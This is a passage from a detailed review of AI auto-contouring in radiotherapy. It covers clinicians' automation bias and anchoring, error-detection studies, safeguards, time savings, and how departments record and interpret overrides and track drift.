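When the two oncologists corrected automatic contours instead of drawing their own, they agreed more closely with each other, but their contours were further from the reference. Their corrections did improve on the unedited contours, which had an average Dice of 0.74. For the bladder and femoral heads, however, which have clearer borders, the corrected contours were generally as good as the manual ones or better.

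Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation. Another is that the oncologists knowingly accepted contours they considered good enough. Anchoring would produce the same pattern, and the study can't distinguish between the three explanations. It involved only two oncologists and one product.

The effect on dose was mixed. When the researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, every plan met the hospital's dose goals for those contours. When they instead applied the first oncologist's corrected contours to plans made for the reference contours, the share of the rectum receiving 65 Gy appeared to be 20.7% rather than 12.9%, still within the 25% limit.

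An experiment at University Hospital Essen provides stronger evidence of anchoring. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 physicians corrected bladder cancer targets on ten daily scans. Each physician saw every scan three times, in separate sessions, with a starting contour from a different method each time. Two methods used image registration guided by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum, and the third copied the earlier contour. The physicians didn't know which method had produced each contour. The researchers measured accuracy on 13 parts of the target surface where the two registration methods differed by more than 5 mm and where nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed the correct position.

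In 151 of 169 comparisons between registration methods (89%), the contour that started further from the correct position was still further from it after physician editing. On average, physicians removed about 30% of the error, so a 10 mm error would shrink to 7 mm. The best physician removed 57%, and at least one removed essentially none. Physicians with more than two years' experience removed about 12 to 13 percentage points more than those with less. Poor image quality may partly explain why physicians corrected so little, since a reviewer who can't see an edge has little reason to move the contour.

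The remaining errors affected the dose. With a 3 mm margin around the worse method's contours, the dose was too low in 38% of the strips of target left outside those contours. After correction, using a consensus of the physicians' contours, the figure was 23%. With a 7 mm margin it was 8%. Guberina and colleagues conclude that margins in adaptive treatment should allow for errors that reviewers leave uncorrected. They selected places with large errors, so these percentages don't describe an average treatment session.

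Radiology experiments show similar effects, though readers in them judge an image instead of moving a line. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, but that group had only five people, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

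Part of the problem may be that people look less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers found a median of 39% of cancers when the AI wrongly indicated there was none, compared with 71% otherwise. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

The evidence on bias is mixed. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, oncologists accepted 85 of 96 manual contours and 89 of 96 corrected automatic ones, and a statistical test showed no sign of bias (p = 0.39). But the sample was small, and acceptance is a less sensitive measure than distance from a known edge.

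### How many deliberate errors reviewers catch

*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* tested staff on the Radiation Planning Assistant without telling them that some cases contained errors. For the contour test, the researchers deleted ten slices from a cervical cancer target. After a display fault forced a restart, none of the physicists noticed the missing slices, even though the gap was visible. Only four physicists took part, and they were not used to being responsible for contours. The researchers concluded that the physicists' review could not serve as a check on contour quality and that oncologists had to check the contours thoroughly.

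In the same study, five radiation therapists checked planning scans and caught 13 of 15 errors. Both misses came from one therapist, who had mentioned every problem aloud but approved all the scans after being distracted. A reviewer who detects an error can still approve the case if the software makes that easy.

Later checks do not reliably make up for a poor contour review. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted plans with simulated errors into a department's weekly peer-review meetings. The physicians detected 55% of the clinically significant problems, so peer review is worth having, but they missed almost half.

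Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, asked five physicists to review 20 automatically generated prostate plans. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and flagged no correct ones. Margins were much harder to check. Two physicists never commented on them and missed every error. The other three found every error but also flagged many correct margins, with false-alarm rates of 37%, 69% and 87%. Adding "standard margin" or "non-standard margin" to the structure names did not help.

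Several imperfect checks can work well together. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which physics review alone detected 63% of errors, while a combination of checks by different staff detected 97%. The improvement depends on the checks having different weaknesses. Adding reviewers will help much less if they all see the same plausible contour and each assumes that someone else has examined it.

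### Tested and untested safeguards

Some direct evidence suggests that checklists help physicists catch errors. Nealon and colleagues gave eight physicists ten automatic plans each, half with deliberate errors, and the physicists found 27 of the 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later, with a 90-item checklist and new plans, they found 35 of 40 (88%). Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone used the checklist second. Most of the physicists found the checklist too long.

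The team cut the list to 18 items and randomly assigned physics residents to review treatment plans with or without it. Residents with the checklist found 70% of the errors, compared with 53% for those without it, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Several people dropped out of the checklist group. Participants reported that the checklist did not lengthen their reviews. The errors were in treatment plans, so a checklist for contouring needs to be tested separately.

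Changing the display can also help. In the hazard tests, four residents caught 75% of the errors in prescription forms. After the researchers reorganised the information, five new residents caught them all. This is encouraging, though the groups were very small.

An uncertainty map colours the parts of a contour where the model's prediction is less certain. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) trained ten versions of a model and measured uncertainty by how much their outputs differed at each voxel. Four oncologists corrected prostate and rectum contours for 35 patients, first without the map and then with it at least four weeks later. Three recorded their editing times, which fell by 14% to 33%. The fourth estimated the same time for both rounds. The oncologists changed half as many voxels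 in the areas of lowest uncertainty.

The maps changed where the oncologists edited, but the study did not show that they caught more errors. The original contours were already very good, and practice may have made the second round faster. Editing less in low-uncertainty areas helps only if the model is right there. If all ten versions make the same mistake, the map will show low uncertainty there and falsely reassure the reviewer. One participant also worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

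*AI can mislead radiologists*, published by AuntMinnieEurope, reports a radiology experiment in which explanations of AI output reduced bias. When the AI output was deliberately altered, the least experienced readers showed automation bias in 41.7% of cases and anchoring in 38.3%, compared with 30.0% and 28.3% for the most experienced. Heatmaps highlighting areas of the image reduced automation bias in the least experienced group to 20.0%.

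Showing staff how much they edit may make them more careful. *Detecting Automation Bias*, a conference poster by Doolan, found that three of four radiographers corrected brain contours less in clinical use than staff had at commissioning. In the ten days after a presentation of the results, one radiographer edited much more, and their average surface Dice between automatic and corrected contours fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The poster doesn't establish whether the extra edits improved the contours.

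Other safeguards are based mainly on expert advice. The college suggests reminding reviewers that they are accountable, in addition to the manual practice and user training described earlier. Buchner and colleagues warn that a loss of contouring skill would matter most in complex cases, where the tools are most likely to fail. An AAPM task group recommends practice on simulated errors because a physicist may check many plans before encountering a serious problem (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review*). These measures are sensible, but their effect on errors in automatic contours is unknown.

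### Automated second checks

Software can look for problems before or after contouring. Checking the scan first can catch unsuitable images before they affect later steps. In one case, AI software turned an MRI of a patient with a metal hip into a synthetic CT that showed soft tissue where the implant should have been. Hip implants were outside the product's intended use, but the software still produced an image.

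In *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect and locate anomalies in MRI scans. They trained a model only on normal scans, including pelvic MRIs from 384 patients with prostate cancer, so the method does not need examples of every possible fault. The model hides parts of a new scan, predicts what a normal patient would have there and compares the prediction with the actual image. Large or improbable differences raise the anomaly score.

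At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model detected 91% of pelvic scans with artificial faults, such as blur and motion. The reported detection rate was also 91% for 36 real anomalies, including hip implants and cropped images. That rate is hard to reconcile with the model reportedly missing all five patients with hydrogel rectal spacers, which would limit detection to 31 of 36, or 86%. The model performed worse on brain scans, where a randomly chosen abnormal scan scored higher than a normal one 81% of the time, compared with 95% for the real pelvic anomalies.

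Even a 5% false-alarm rate can create more work than it seems. If 20 of 1,000 scans are abnormal and the model detects 91% of them, it will correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag 49, so almost three in four alarms would be false. Kadhim and colleagues did not test whether flagged scans led to worse contours or whether unflagged scans were safe. A department would have to set its own alarm threshold and should continue to identify patients with spacers from their records.

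After contouring, a second model can outline the same organs, and software can flag large disagreements. The models should differ in their training data and design, because similar models may make the same mistake. Disagreement in shape is also a weak indicator of harm. In experiments summarised in *Theme Correction*, experts rated as worse 46% of contour variations that had an equivalent effect on dose, which would lead to unnecessary corrections.

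*A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* (Poel, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes software that combines a second contouring model with predicted dose. A dose model estimates the planned dose from the scan, the target and the organ contours. The software enlarges and shrinks each organ contour by a typical error and calculates how much the organ's predicted dose changes. It gives points for disagreement with the second model, for a dose near the organ's limit and for sensitivity to contour errors. It flags contours with three or more points for review but doesn't give the reason, to avoid steering the reviewer.

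The researchers tested this on 507 contours of 17 organs in 30 patients with brain tumours, after altering the reference contours by hand to imitate realistic errors. Based on new treatment plans and shape measures, 180 contours needed attention.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Needed attention | 173 | 7 |
| Did not need attention | 144 | 183 |

The software flagged 96% of the contours that needed attention, but also 44% of those that didn't. If staff had reviewed only the flagged contours, they would have skipped 190. Seven of these needed attention, including an optic nerve and a cochlea, and they came from six of the 30 patients. The flags are useful for deciding which contours to review first and spend the most time on, but they don't justify leaving the rest unchecked.

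The result may also be optimistic because people created the errors, whereas a real tool could make a mistake that the second model shares. An earlier checker cited by Poel and colleagues detected 94% of manually created errors, but 85% of major errors and only 37% of minor ones. The brain system depends on a dose model trained on one disease and one treatment technique, so other departments could not assume that it would work for them.

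### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Abhishek Puri, a radiation oncologist in India, writes in an opinion article for NDTV that an AI tool does not save the time it was sold to save if a person checks every output, but that without checks, a clinician signs something they have not verified.

Checking an AI tool's reading of an X-ray may require reading the whole image again. But contouring also involves drawing, often on many slices, and a reviewer can examine a good outline faster than they could draw it. In *BAT-RM* (2026), a study of a cervical cancer tool, experts needed an average of 49 minutes to contour a patient by hand and 12 minutes with AI. The least experienced group's time fell from 152 minutes to 29. The software took about 20 seconds, so almost all the remaining time was human work.

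The study's accuracy figures are puzzling. Experts edited an average of only 0.4 slices per case, which could hardly have raised the overlap score from 0.947 for the model alone to 0.986 for the final contours. The time savings are more plausible, since the head and neck study described earlier also found a saving of more than half, even with checking and correction included.

Reports from routine use also suggest that contouring tools save time. The University of Pennsylvania introduced a commercial tool across 15 sites in 2022. In AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026), Rafe McBeth, the university's director of AI, reports that it saved about 30 minutes per patient on organs at risk and about 15,000 clinical hours over three years. It's unclear how the team measured the saving or whether it accounts for all the time spent checking. In *Contouring in transition*, 88.8% of respondents reported saving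 time on organs, and about 41% estimated 11 to 20 minutes per case. These are impressions, but broadly consistent with Pennsylvania's figure.

The time saved in Pennsylvania did not shorten treatment planning overall, because patients reached the next stage sooner and created a bottleneck there. McBeth also says that the department cannot simply count those hours as a gain, because it needs them to build teams for the next AI tools.

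The second half of Puri's dilemma is harder to answer because an unedited contour may have been reviewed carefully or not at all. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), a study with 17 oncologists and 305 cases, experts left the AI output unedited 65.7% of the time. The least experienced oncologists consulted colleagues in 51.6% of cases without AI and 13.5% with it. The contours improved, so some of those consultations may have been unnecessary, but in daily practice the same drop could also reflect misplaced confidence.

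A department can save time by reviewing all of the output but editing it selectively. Van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues evaluated a workflow on past patients in which staff make only the changes that dose criteria require (*Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*). They estimate that it would save 45 minutes of active work per patient. They found no correlation between shape measures and dose that could identify which contours are worth editing, so staff cannot rely on shape scores to make that choice.

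The time saving is real if it comes from less drawing, but Puri's objection holds if it depends on skipping slices or approving contours unseen. A department should time the complete review, including organs that need no edits, and reserve that time in staff schedules. The tool saves no time on organs whose contours take as long to check and correct as to draw, as one study found for the bowel.

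## Recording and interpreting clinicians' overrides

A clinician ends every review by accepting, editing, redrawing or rejecting the tool's contour. A department that records these decisions can find organs the tool often gets wrong, patients it fails on and staff who work differently from their colleagues. The records show how much a clinician changed a contour, but more evidence is needed to find out why and whether the result was better.

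### What a record contains

The most important items in the record are the unedited automatic contour and the approved one. Keeping both lets staff compare them again later, with a different measure if necessary. The record also needs the software version, the scan protocol, the roles of the people who edited and approved the contour, the times, the action and a short code for the reason. Without the version and protocol, staff cannot tell whether a run of edits began with a software update or a change to the scanner.

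An invented record for the lung cancer example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient and structure | Patient code 0417, oesophagus |
| Scan protocol | Planning CT of the chest, no contrast agent, 3 mm slices, scanner 2 |
| Software | Contouring product version 4.2, chest model 7 |
| Automatic contour | Saved 12 March, 09:14, read-only |
| Editor | Dosimetrist, 12 March, 11:30 |
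| Action | Edited |
| Reason code | Wrong length |
| Comment | Contour stopped five slices early, level with the tumour |
| Approver | Oncologist, 13 March, 16:40, no further change |
| Approved contour | Saved 13 March, 16:41, read-only |
| Shape comparison | Surface Dice 0.97 at 3 mm; added path length 31 cm |
| Mean dose in the approved plan | 18 Gy on the automatic contour, 20 Gy on the approved one |

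The automatic contour of the oesophagus missed slices beside the tumour, so it understated the organ's mean dose by 2 Gy. This edit would look trivial if judged by surface Dice alone.

Software can fill in almost everything in an override record except the reason and the comment. The list of reason codes has to be short enough for a busy dosimetrist to use in seconds. Six codes would cover most edits: wrong length, wrong tissue, image artefact, unusual anatomy, different local definition and appearance only. The Royal College of Radiologists advises staff to record each error they identify, so that the department can see whether it recurs and perhaps report it to the manufacturer.

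Staff can also grade the size of an edit. In *Varian ethos online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, users called an edit minor if fewer than 10% of slices needed small changes. They called it moderate if more slices needed small changes or a few needed major ones, and major if it went beyond that, including deleting the contour and starting again. Such grades are quick to give but, like the rating scales used in commissioning, don't show whether the edit matters for the dose.

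### Saving the contours without losing the version

The simplest way to capture overrides is to export the structure file, which lists the points of every contour, twice. The Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven does this, according to *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025). The planning software saves one copy as soon as it has drawn the contours and another after the oncologist has approved the plan. Both copies use the coordinates of the same scan, so staff can compare them without storing the images again, and each patient's data takes up only about 3 MB.

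The files follow DICOM, the standard format for medical images and related data. Most manufacturers write the name and version of the contouring software into the header, the descriptive part of the file. But when another system imports the file and exports it again, the new file may lack that information. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that this breaks the audit trail and makes it harder to track a particular version's performance over time. The simplest remedy it suggests is to archive the original files. A department with a separate contouring system should therefore archive the files directly from that system.

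Automatic comparison can fail for simple reasons. At Imperial College Healthcare in London, Mason and colleagues had to leave 6% of patients out of an audit because their script couldn't select the right case. The script also missed any organ that a clinician had given a non-standard name. Renaming contours after review, which the college suggests as a check, would cause the same problem unless the record keeps both names.

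Planners sometimes trim an organ where it overlaps the target, and a copy of the contours saved after planning would show this as an override. Saving another copy at the end of the contour review keeps these trims separate from the reviewers' edits. If the dosimetrist and the oncologist review the contours in turn, a copy saved after each review also shows who changed what. Before relying on comparisons between copies, staff should send some untouched contours through the whole workflow and confirm that the software reports no edits.

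*Development of a Scalable and Maintainable QA Platform for Monitoring AI-Based Autocontouring* (Palazzo, Paganelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the San Raffaele hospital in Milan. A script collects scans and contours from the planning software, calculates Dice and Hausdorff distance, and plots them over time for each organ and clinician. Open-source software handles storage and display. The first results, published in ESTRO's 2026 abstract book, covered 66 patients with prostate cancer. Average Dice between automatic and approved contours was 0.96 for the bladder and 0.94 for the rectum. Only four bladders and one rectum scored below 0.80, the hospital's definition of a major edit. Palazzo and colleagues saw no trend over time, but the patients were treated over only six months.

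Planning software may also log how long each edit took. In *Using audit log time stamps to assess editing time*, De Kerf, Claessens and colleagues (2026) used logs that list the organ, drawing tool and duration of every editing action. For 54 structures, the logged times closely matched manual timings, with a correlation of 0.98. Across 14,377 organs, the correlation between editing time and added path length was only 0.28, and it ranged from −0.15 to 0.60 for individual organs. Vaassen and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.87 in 20 patients.

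The difference may arise because the Dutch study timed one technician, whereas the Antwerp logs came from routine work with brushes, pencils and other tools. A department that has such logs should use them directly instead of estimating minutes from path length. However, logs of editing actions can't show how long a reviewer looked at a contour before leaving it alone.

### What an edit can mean

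An edit shows that a clinician preferred a different outline. The automatic contour may have been wrong, but there are other explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Oesophagus contour ends too early | An independent contour is closer to the edited version |
| Local convention | Model includes the neck of the femur and the department does not | Most staff make the same change in most patients |
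| Personal style | One dosimetrist edits every organ more than colleagues do | The pattern follows the person across many patients |
| Cosmetic change | Smoother kidney edge far from the target | The dose to the organ barely changes |
| Mistaken correction | Reviewer extends the heart contour into the wrong tissue | An independent contour is closer to the automatic version |

Clinicians' corrections are mistaken often enough to be worth checking. Van Acht and colleagues investigated 93 contours with unusually large or small edits and attributed 12 of them to human error.

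Unedited contours are harder to interpret because the record is the same whether the contour was good, the reviewer chose to leave a harmless error or nobody noticed an error. Uncorrected harmless errors should be fairly common in a department that follows the college's advice to edit only what affects the plan. A code for "error seen, left unchanged" would let reviewers record these cases with a single click. It would also stop staff from counting every unedited contour as a success for the tool.

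### Finding the right explanation

A reason code is the easiest evidence to collect, but it records only what the reviewer believed, so it can't reveal a mistaken correction or an error the reviewer missed.

Dose calculations can show which edits matter. Staff compare the dose that the approved plan gives to the automatic contour with the dose it gives to the approved contour, as in the invented record. Software should do the calculation, since clinicians often overestimate the harm from a change in a contour. Staff can also make a new plan from the automatic contour to see what dose the patient would have received without the edit, but this is practical for only a few cases.

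Holm, Hjelt and colleagues at Aarhus University Hospital followed this approach in *Continuous Monitoring of AI-Based OAR Segmentation in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy*, an abstract in ESTRO's 2026 collection. They archived both versions of each contour and compared doses for 118 patients. For most organs, fewer than 2% of contours were outliers in shape, but about 20% were for the pharyngeal constrictors, which are used in swallowing. These muscles are so thin relative to the voxels that small changes have a large effect on the score. The average dose difference was close to zero for every structure, but the 95% interval for the brainstem ran from −2.3 to 2.9 Gy. A difference of almost 3 Gy could matter to a patient whose dose is near the limit.

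*Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* found only a moderate correlation between how closely contours agreed in shape and how much the doses differed. Distance from the planning target volume was especially useful for finding organs whose contours agreed well but whose doses did not.

Edits to targets are more likely to matter. *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer* cites a study in which plans based on unedited contours were worse than those based on corrected ones, particularly for mobile targets such as the uterus. It is still unclear which corrections were necessary and which only lengthened the session.

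Blinded re-contouring is the most direct way to judge whether an edit improved a contour. A colleague who has seen neither version outlines the organ from scratch, and staff measure how far each version lies from the new contour. The sample has to include unedited contours, because those may contain errors that nobody caught. It can be small, perhaps ten patients every few months, with extra cases for organs that have puzzling results. If the difference between the two versions is smaller than the usual variation between observers, staff can't conclude that either one is better.

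A department can also compare its current contours with older ones. *Know your model* (Nicholson, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dublin audit of 4,291 organ contours from before and after the introduction of auto-contouring. The team looked for systematic changes in average organ volume and used dose differences above 10 Gy to find gross errors. If approved heart contours become larger after go-live, for example, the tool may have shifted the department's practice even if the edit records look reassuring. A change in the kinds of patient treated could also make the contours larger, so the two patient groups need to be similar.

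### The Imperial College audit

Mason and colleagues compared automatic and approved contours for 1,255 patients treated over 18 months. About 40 people worked on the contours. Every two months, a script calculated surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance and counted the unedited contours. Average surface Dice rose from 0.87 to 0.97, and the share of unedited contours rose from 21.5% to 40%.

Three changes explain part of this. After two months, the department began to include the neck of the femur in its femoral head contours, as the model already did. After about four months, staff set the software to enlarge its spinal cord contour by 1 mm because they considered the original less generous than their own. The model's contour of the heart and part of the pulmonary artery had stopped too low until the vendor updated it about six months after go-live. When Mason and colleagues excluded these organs,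 surface Dice was similar in every period, but the unedited rate still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

Most of the remaining change was therefore in edits too small to alter surface Dice much. Staff said they made fewer of these edits because they had started to follow the contouring guidelines more consistently and had stopped changing parts of contours that wouldn't affect the plan. Mason and colleagues think automation bias probably also contributed, but they couldn't separate it from a deliberate change in practice.

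The mix of patients may also have contributed. From the seventh month, other software handled simple prostate cases, which removed many bladder and rectum contours from the audit. Staff edited these contours more often than most. If the overall rate of unedited contours pools all organs, removing them would have raised it even if nobody worked differently. This can't explain the whole rise, because editing had already decreased after the first two months.

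The results for individual organs are more informative than the overall average:

| Organ | Unedited rate | Average surface Dice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal canal | 83% | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Bladder | 15% | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Oesophagus | 39% | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Small bowel | 38% | 0.87 | 0.24 |

Staff changed most bladder contours, but only slightly. They left more than a third of the small bowel contours alone and made very large changes to some of the others. The oesophagus results led to the discovery of a software fault that occasionally made the tool outline only the lower part of the organ. In one two-month period, this happened in 5 of 11 patients. The department reported the problem to the vendor.

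Mason and colleagues also investigated individual outliers. Some patients had unusual anatomy, such as transplanted kidneys, a bladder of only 2.5 cm³ or a trachea that split into three. An image artefact had spoiled one parotid contour, and someone had used the wrong contouring tool for a patient with a brain tumour. In a few cases, the reviewer had edited an airway or heart contour incorrectly. In all these cases, either staff had already corrected the automatic contour or the problem had no clinical effect. This is reassuring about the errors the audit could detect, but the audit would have given a perfect score to a wrong contour that a reviewer approved unchanged.

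### Why closer agreement does not prove better contours

An override record measures the distance between the automatic and approved contours. What matters to the patient is the distance between the approved contour and the organ itself. Suppose an automatic contour is 10 mm out at one edge and reviewers typically remove 60% of such an error. The size of their edits could halve for opposite reasons:

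| | Error in the automatic contour | Share removed | Size of the edit | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 mm | 60% | 6 mm | 4 mm |
| Later, with a better model | 5 mm | 60% | 3 mm | 2 mm |
| Later, with less careful review | 10 mm | 30% | 3 mm | 7 mm |

Agreement between the automatic and approved contours improves by the same amount with a better model as with less careful review, but the remaining error halves with the better model and nearly doubles with the less careful review.

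In an Essen experiment on bladder cancer targets, Guberina and colleagues compared physicians' edits to pairs of contours. In 119 of 169 comparisons, physicians made the larger change to the contour that had started further from the correct position. Large edits were therefore a useful sign of a poor automatic contour. But these contours usually remained the less accurate of the pair after editing, so a large edit did not mean that the error had been fully corrected.

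A study of rectal cancer treatment at a Beijing hospital shows how a change in workflow alone can raise agreement. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, compared three groups of 50 patients. Before May 2018, oncologists drew all contours by hand. They then edited contours from the hospital's first model until December 2024, when a second model replaced it. The researchers later ran the first model on the scans that oncologists had contoured by hand.

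| Patients | Automatic contour | Approved contour | Average Dice, organs | Average Dice, clinical target volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | First model, run afterwards | Drawn by hand | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| After introduction | First model | Edited from the first model | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| After the update | Second model | Edited from the second model | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Agreement on organs rose from 0.80 to 0.88 although the model was the same. The groups were similar in age, sex, cancer stage and tumour position, and the scan settings had not changed. The most likely explanation is that oncologists ended up closer to the automatic contour when they started from it. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the system may have guided them. The figures can't show whether this made the contours better or worse. Agreement on the target hardly changed, perhaps because the model already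 agreed well with manual contours there.

The later rise from 0.88 to 0.95 is also ambiguous on its own, because the second model may have drawn better contours or oncologists may have become more willing to accept them after six years of using the software.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 21 patients and six oncologists, divided into three pairs. Each pair contoured seven patients by hand, seven with help from the first model and seven with help from the second, and nobody contoured the same patient twice. The average total time was 41 minutes by hand, 22 minutes with the first model and 17 minutes with the second. In the same order, average Dice against the reference was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 for organs and 0.91, 0.93 and 0.94 for the target. The difference between the models for the target could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

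The reference was the hospital's final treatment contours. If those had started as automatic contours, the comparison would favour the oncologists who used the models. A blinded rating avoids this problem. Two senior oncologists scored the unedited output from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. The average was 3.26 for the first model and 4.02 for the second. Six of the first model's 21 contours scored 4 or higher, as did 20 of the second's. These scores are better evidence of improvement than the rise in agreement with edited contours. Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect on dose.

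The study also reports that the average failure rate fell from 3.3% to 0.64%. A failure meant unusually poor agreement with the approved contour, so an error that every reviewer missed would not have counted. The failures that reviewers corrected are still useful for training staff. For example, the software labelled a pelvic floor muscle as cancerous lymph nodes and an enlarged prostate as part of the bladder. It also performed poorly on frail patients who lay on their backs because they couldn't lie face down.

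*ESR Essentials*, a European guide for radiologists, treats rising Dice scores and falling adjustment time as possible signs of automation bias if the model has not changed. But the Imperial audit shows that less editing can also have harmless causes. A department that sees this pattern should compare a sample of approved contours with independent ones before concluding that staff have become careless or that the tool has improved.

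### Comparing and tracking individual staff

Department-wide averages can hide large differences in how individuals edit. In *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, Nealon, Han and Kry (2024) studied the contours of 500 patients with head and neck cancer. Unusually large edits affected between 1% (brain) and 11% (left optic nerve) of an organ's contours. When the researchers investigated these edits, they found that some patients had been in an unexpected position, and some staff had departed from standard practice or preferred a different style. One dosimetrist edited more than the others across all organs.

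Nealon and colleagues also plotted how much each of five dosimetrists edited over time. Editing decreased in 27 of 150 plots (18%), which might reflect automation bias. Some of these decreases would occur by chance, and several may come from the same habit in one person. The method is more useful for choosing whose contours to examine than for proving that someone has become complacent.

The amount of editing also doesn't show who does the best work. *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use* (Simões, van der Velden and colleagues, 2026) compared five radiographers who edited head and neck contours at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. For each radiographer and organ, the researchers selected the cases with the least, median and most editing. All five then judged the contours without knowing who had edited them.

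One radiographer edited the left parotid gland significantly less than the others, and colleagues accepted an average of 2.2 of that person's 3 parotid contours. Another made larger changes to the oral cavity and also averaged 2.2. The lowest average was 1.8, for a radiographer whose edits to a salivary gland under the jaw were inconsistent. Both light and heavy editing were therefore associated with lower acceptance. With only three contours for each person and organ, these results justify a closer look at editing habits but not ranking staff. One judge also consistently gave lower ratings than the rest.

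A physician's experience and a contour's purpose also affect editing. *Large Scale Breast Subset Analysis of Practice Patterns*, by Dubrowski, Prashad and colleagues, covers 3,242 structures from 207 breast cancer plans at Stanford. Physicians edited 53% of the contours that appeared to serve as targets and 8% of the others. Two breast specialists edited 60% of the target contours, while the other physicians edited 36%.

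All the edits to lymph node regions made them smaller, and edits on the left side came with a slightly lower dose to the heart. The specialists may have known the anatomy better or been more determined to protect the heart. The lower dose is a benefit only if the smaller target still includes all the tissue that needs treatment, and checking that would require an independent review. In this case, the people who edited less may need more attention than those who edited more.

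Showing staff their own results can change their behaviour quickly, as it did for one radiographer in the Cyprus poster by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*. Across more than 400 patients, staff there had edited 13 of 14 structures less in routine use than at commissioning. But staff who know that the department is checking for too little editing can pass the check by editing more, even where the contours don't need it. Two employees of Inpictura, which makes the tracking software, co-authored both this poster and the Dutch study, so independent evaluations would be valuable.

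A fair comparison between clinicians has to account for their patients, since someone who takes the difficult cases will edit more. It is sensible to leave names out of routine reports, discuss individual results with the person concerned first and look at a sample of their contours before drawing conclusions. Staff who expect the records to be used against them have little reason to enter an honest code such as "error seen, left unchanged".

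Departments can also use the records to teach all staff, and Mason and colleagues suggest regular training with examples from the audit. In Dublin, the audit was the first step in assessing whether staff still knew the model's weaknesses three years after its introduction.

### Using overrides to retrain a model

Approved contours contain errors that reviewers missed or chose to leave, along with personal habits and mistaken corrections. This makes them flawed training data, even though they are local, plentiful and already paid for. Van Acht and colleagues warn against using them as a gold standard for training or validation, because their hospital told staff not to spend too much time on changes without clinical effect. A model trained on those contours could learn an error that was harmless in one patient and repeat it in another whose tumour lies next to the same organ.

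Retraining on partly corrected contours also passes on part of the original error. Suppose a model places an edge 10 mm too far out and reviewers remove 30% of the error, the average in Essen. A new model that reproduced the approved contours perfectly would still be 7 mm out. If reviewers again removed 30%, two more rounds of retraining would reduce the error to 4.9 mm and then 3.4 mm. The error would stop shrinking once reviewers could no longer notice it. Retraining on accurate contours drawn from scratch could correct the error in one round.

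Overrides are more useful for choosing which patients to include in the training data. The Eindhoven team saved five cases to discuss with the manufacturer, including patients with fluid in the lungs, air-filled bowel close to the lungs and a pocket of fluid under the armpit. Experts can then outline the organs in such cases from scratch, without seeing the automatic contour. Most departments that use a commercial product can't retrain it, but they can send the manufacturer well-documented examples. The improved heart contour at Imperial came from this kind of feedback.

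## Why performance changes after go-live

The amount of editing staff do to a tool's contours often changes in the months and years after go-live. Drift is a change over time in a tool's performance or in the data it receives. A commercial contouring model normally stays fixed between updates and doesn't learn from the patients it processes. If its results change, the cause must be the scans, the contours that staff compare it with, or a new software version.

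### Four sources of change

Routine monitoring measures the agreement between the contour a model draws on a patient's scan and the contour that clinicians approve. A change in the scans, the model, the department's contouring standard or the people who apply that standard can alter this agreement.

| Source | Example | Automatic contour | Effect on editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients with prostate cancer start to receive rectal spacers | Less accurate in those patients | More, in those patients |
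| Clinical standard | The department adds the pulmonary artery to its heart contour | Same as before, but no longer fits the protocol | More, in every patient |
| Software | A new version ends the rectum contour too early | Less accurate in some patients | More, from the day of the update |
| Users | Reviewers become more willing to accept errors | Same as before | Less |

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI deteriorates, uses the standard statistical terms covariate shift and concept shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for each input does not, so P(Y | X) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, for example because a new guideline gives a different answer for the same patient. If Y is the approved contour, less careful review also changes P(Y | X), so edit statistics alone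 can't distinguish a new guideline from a change in reviewers' habits.

### New scans and new patients

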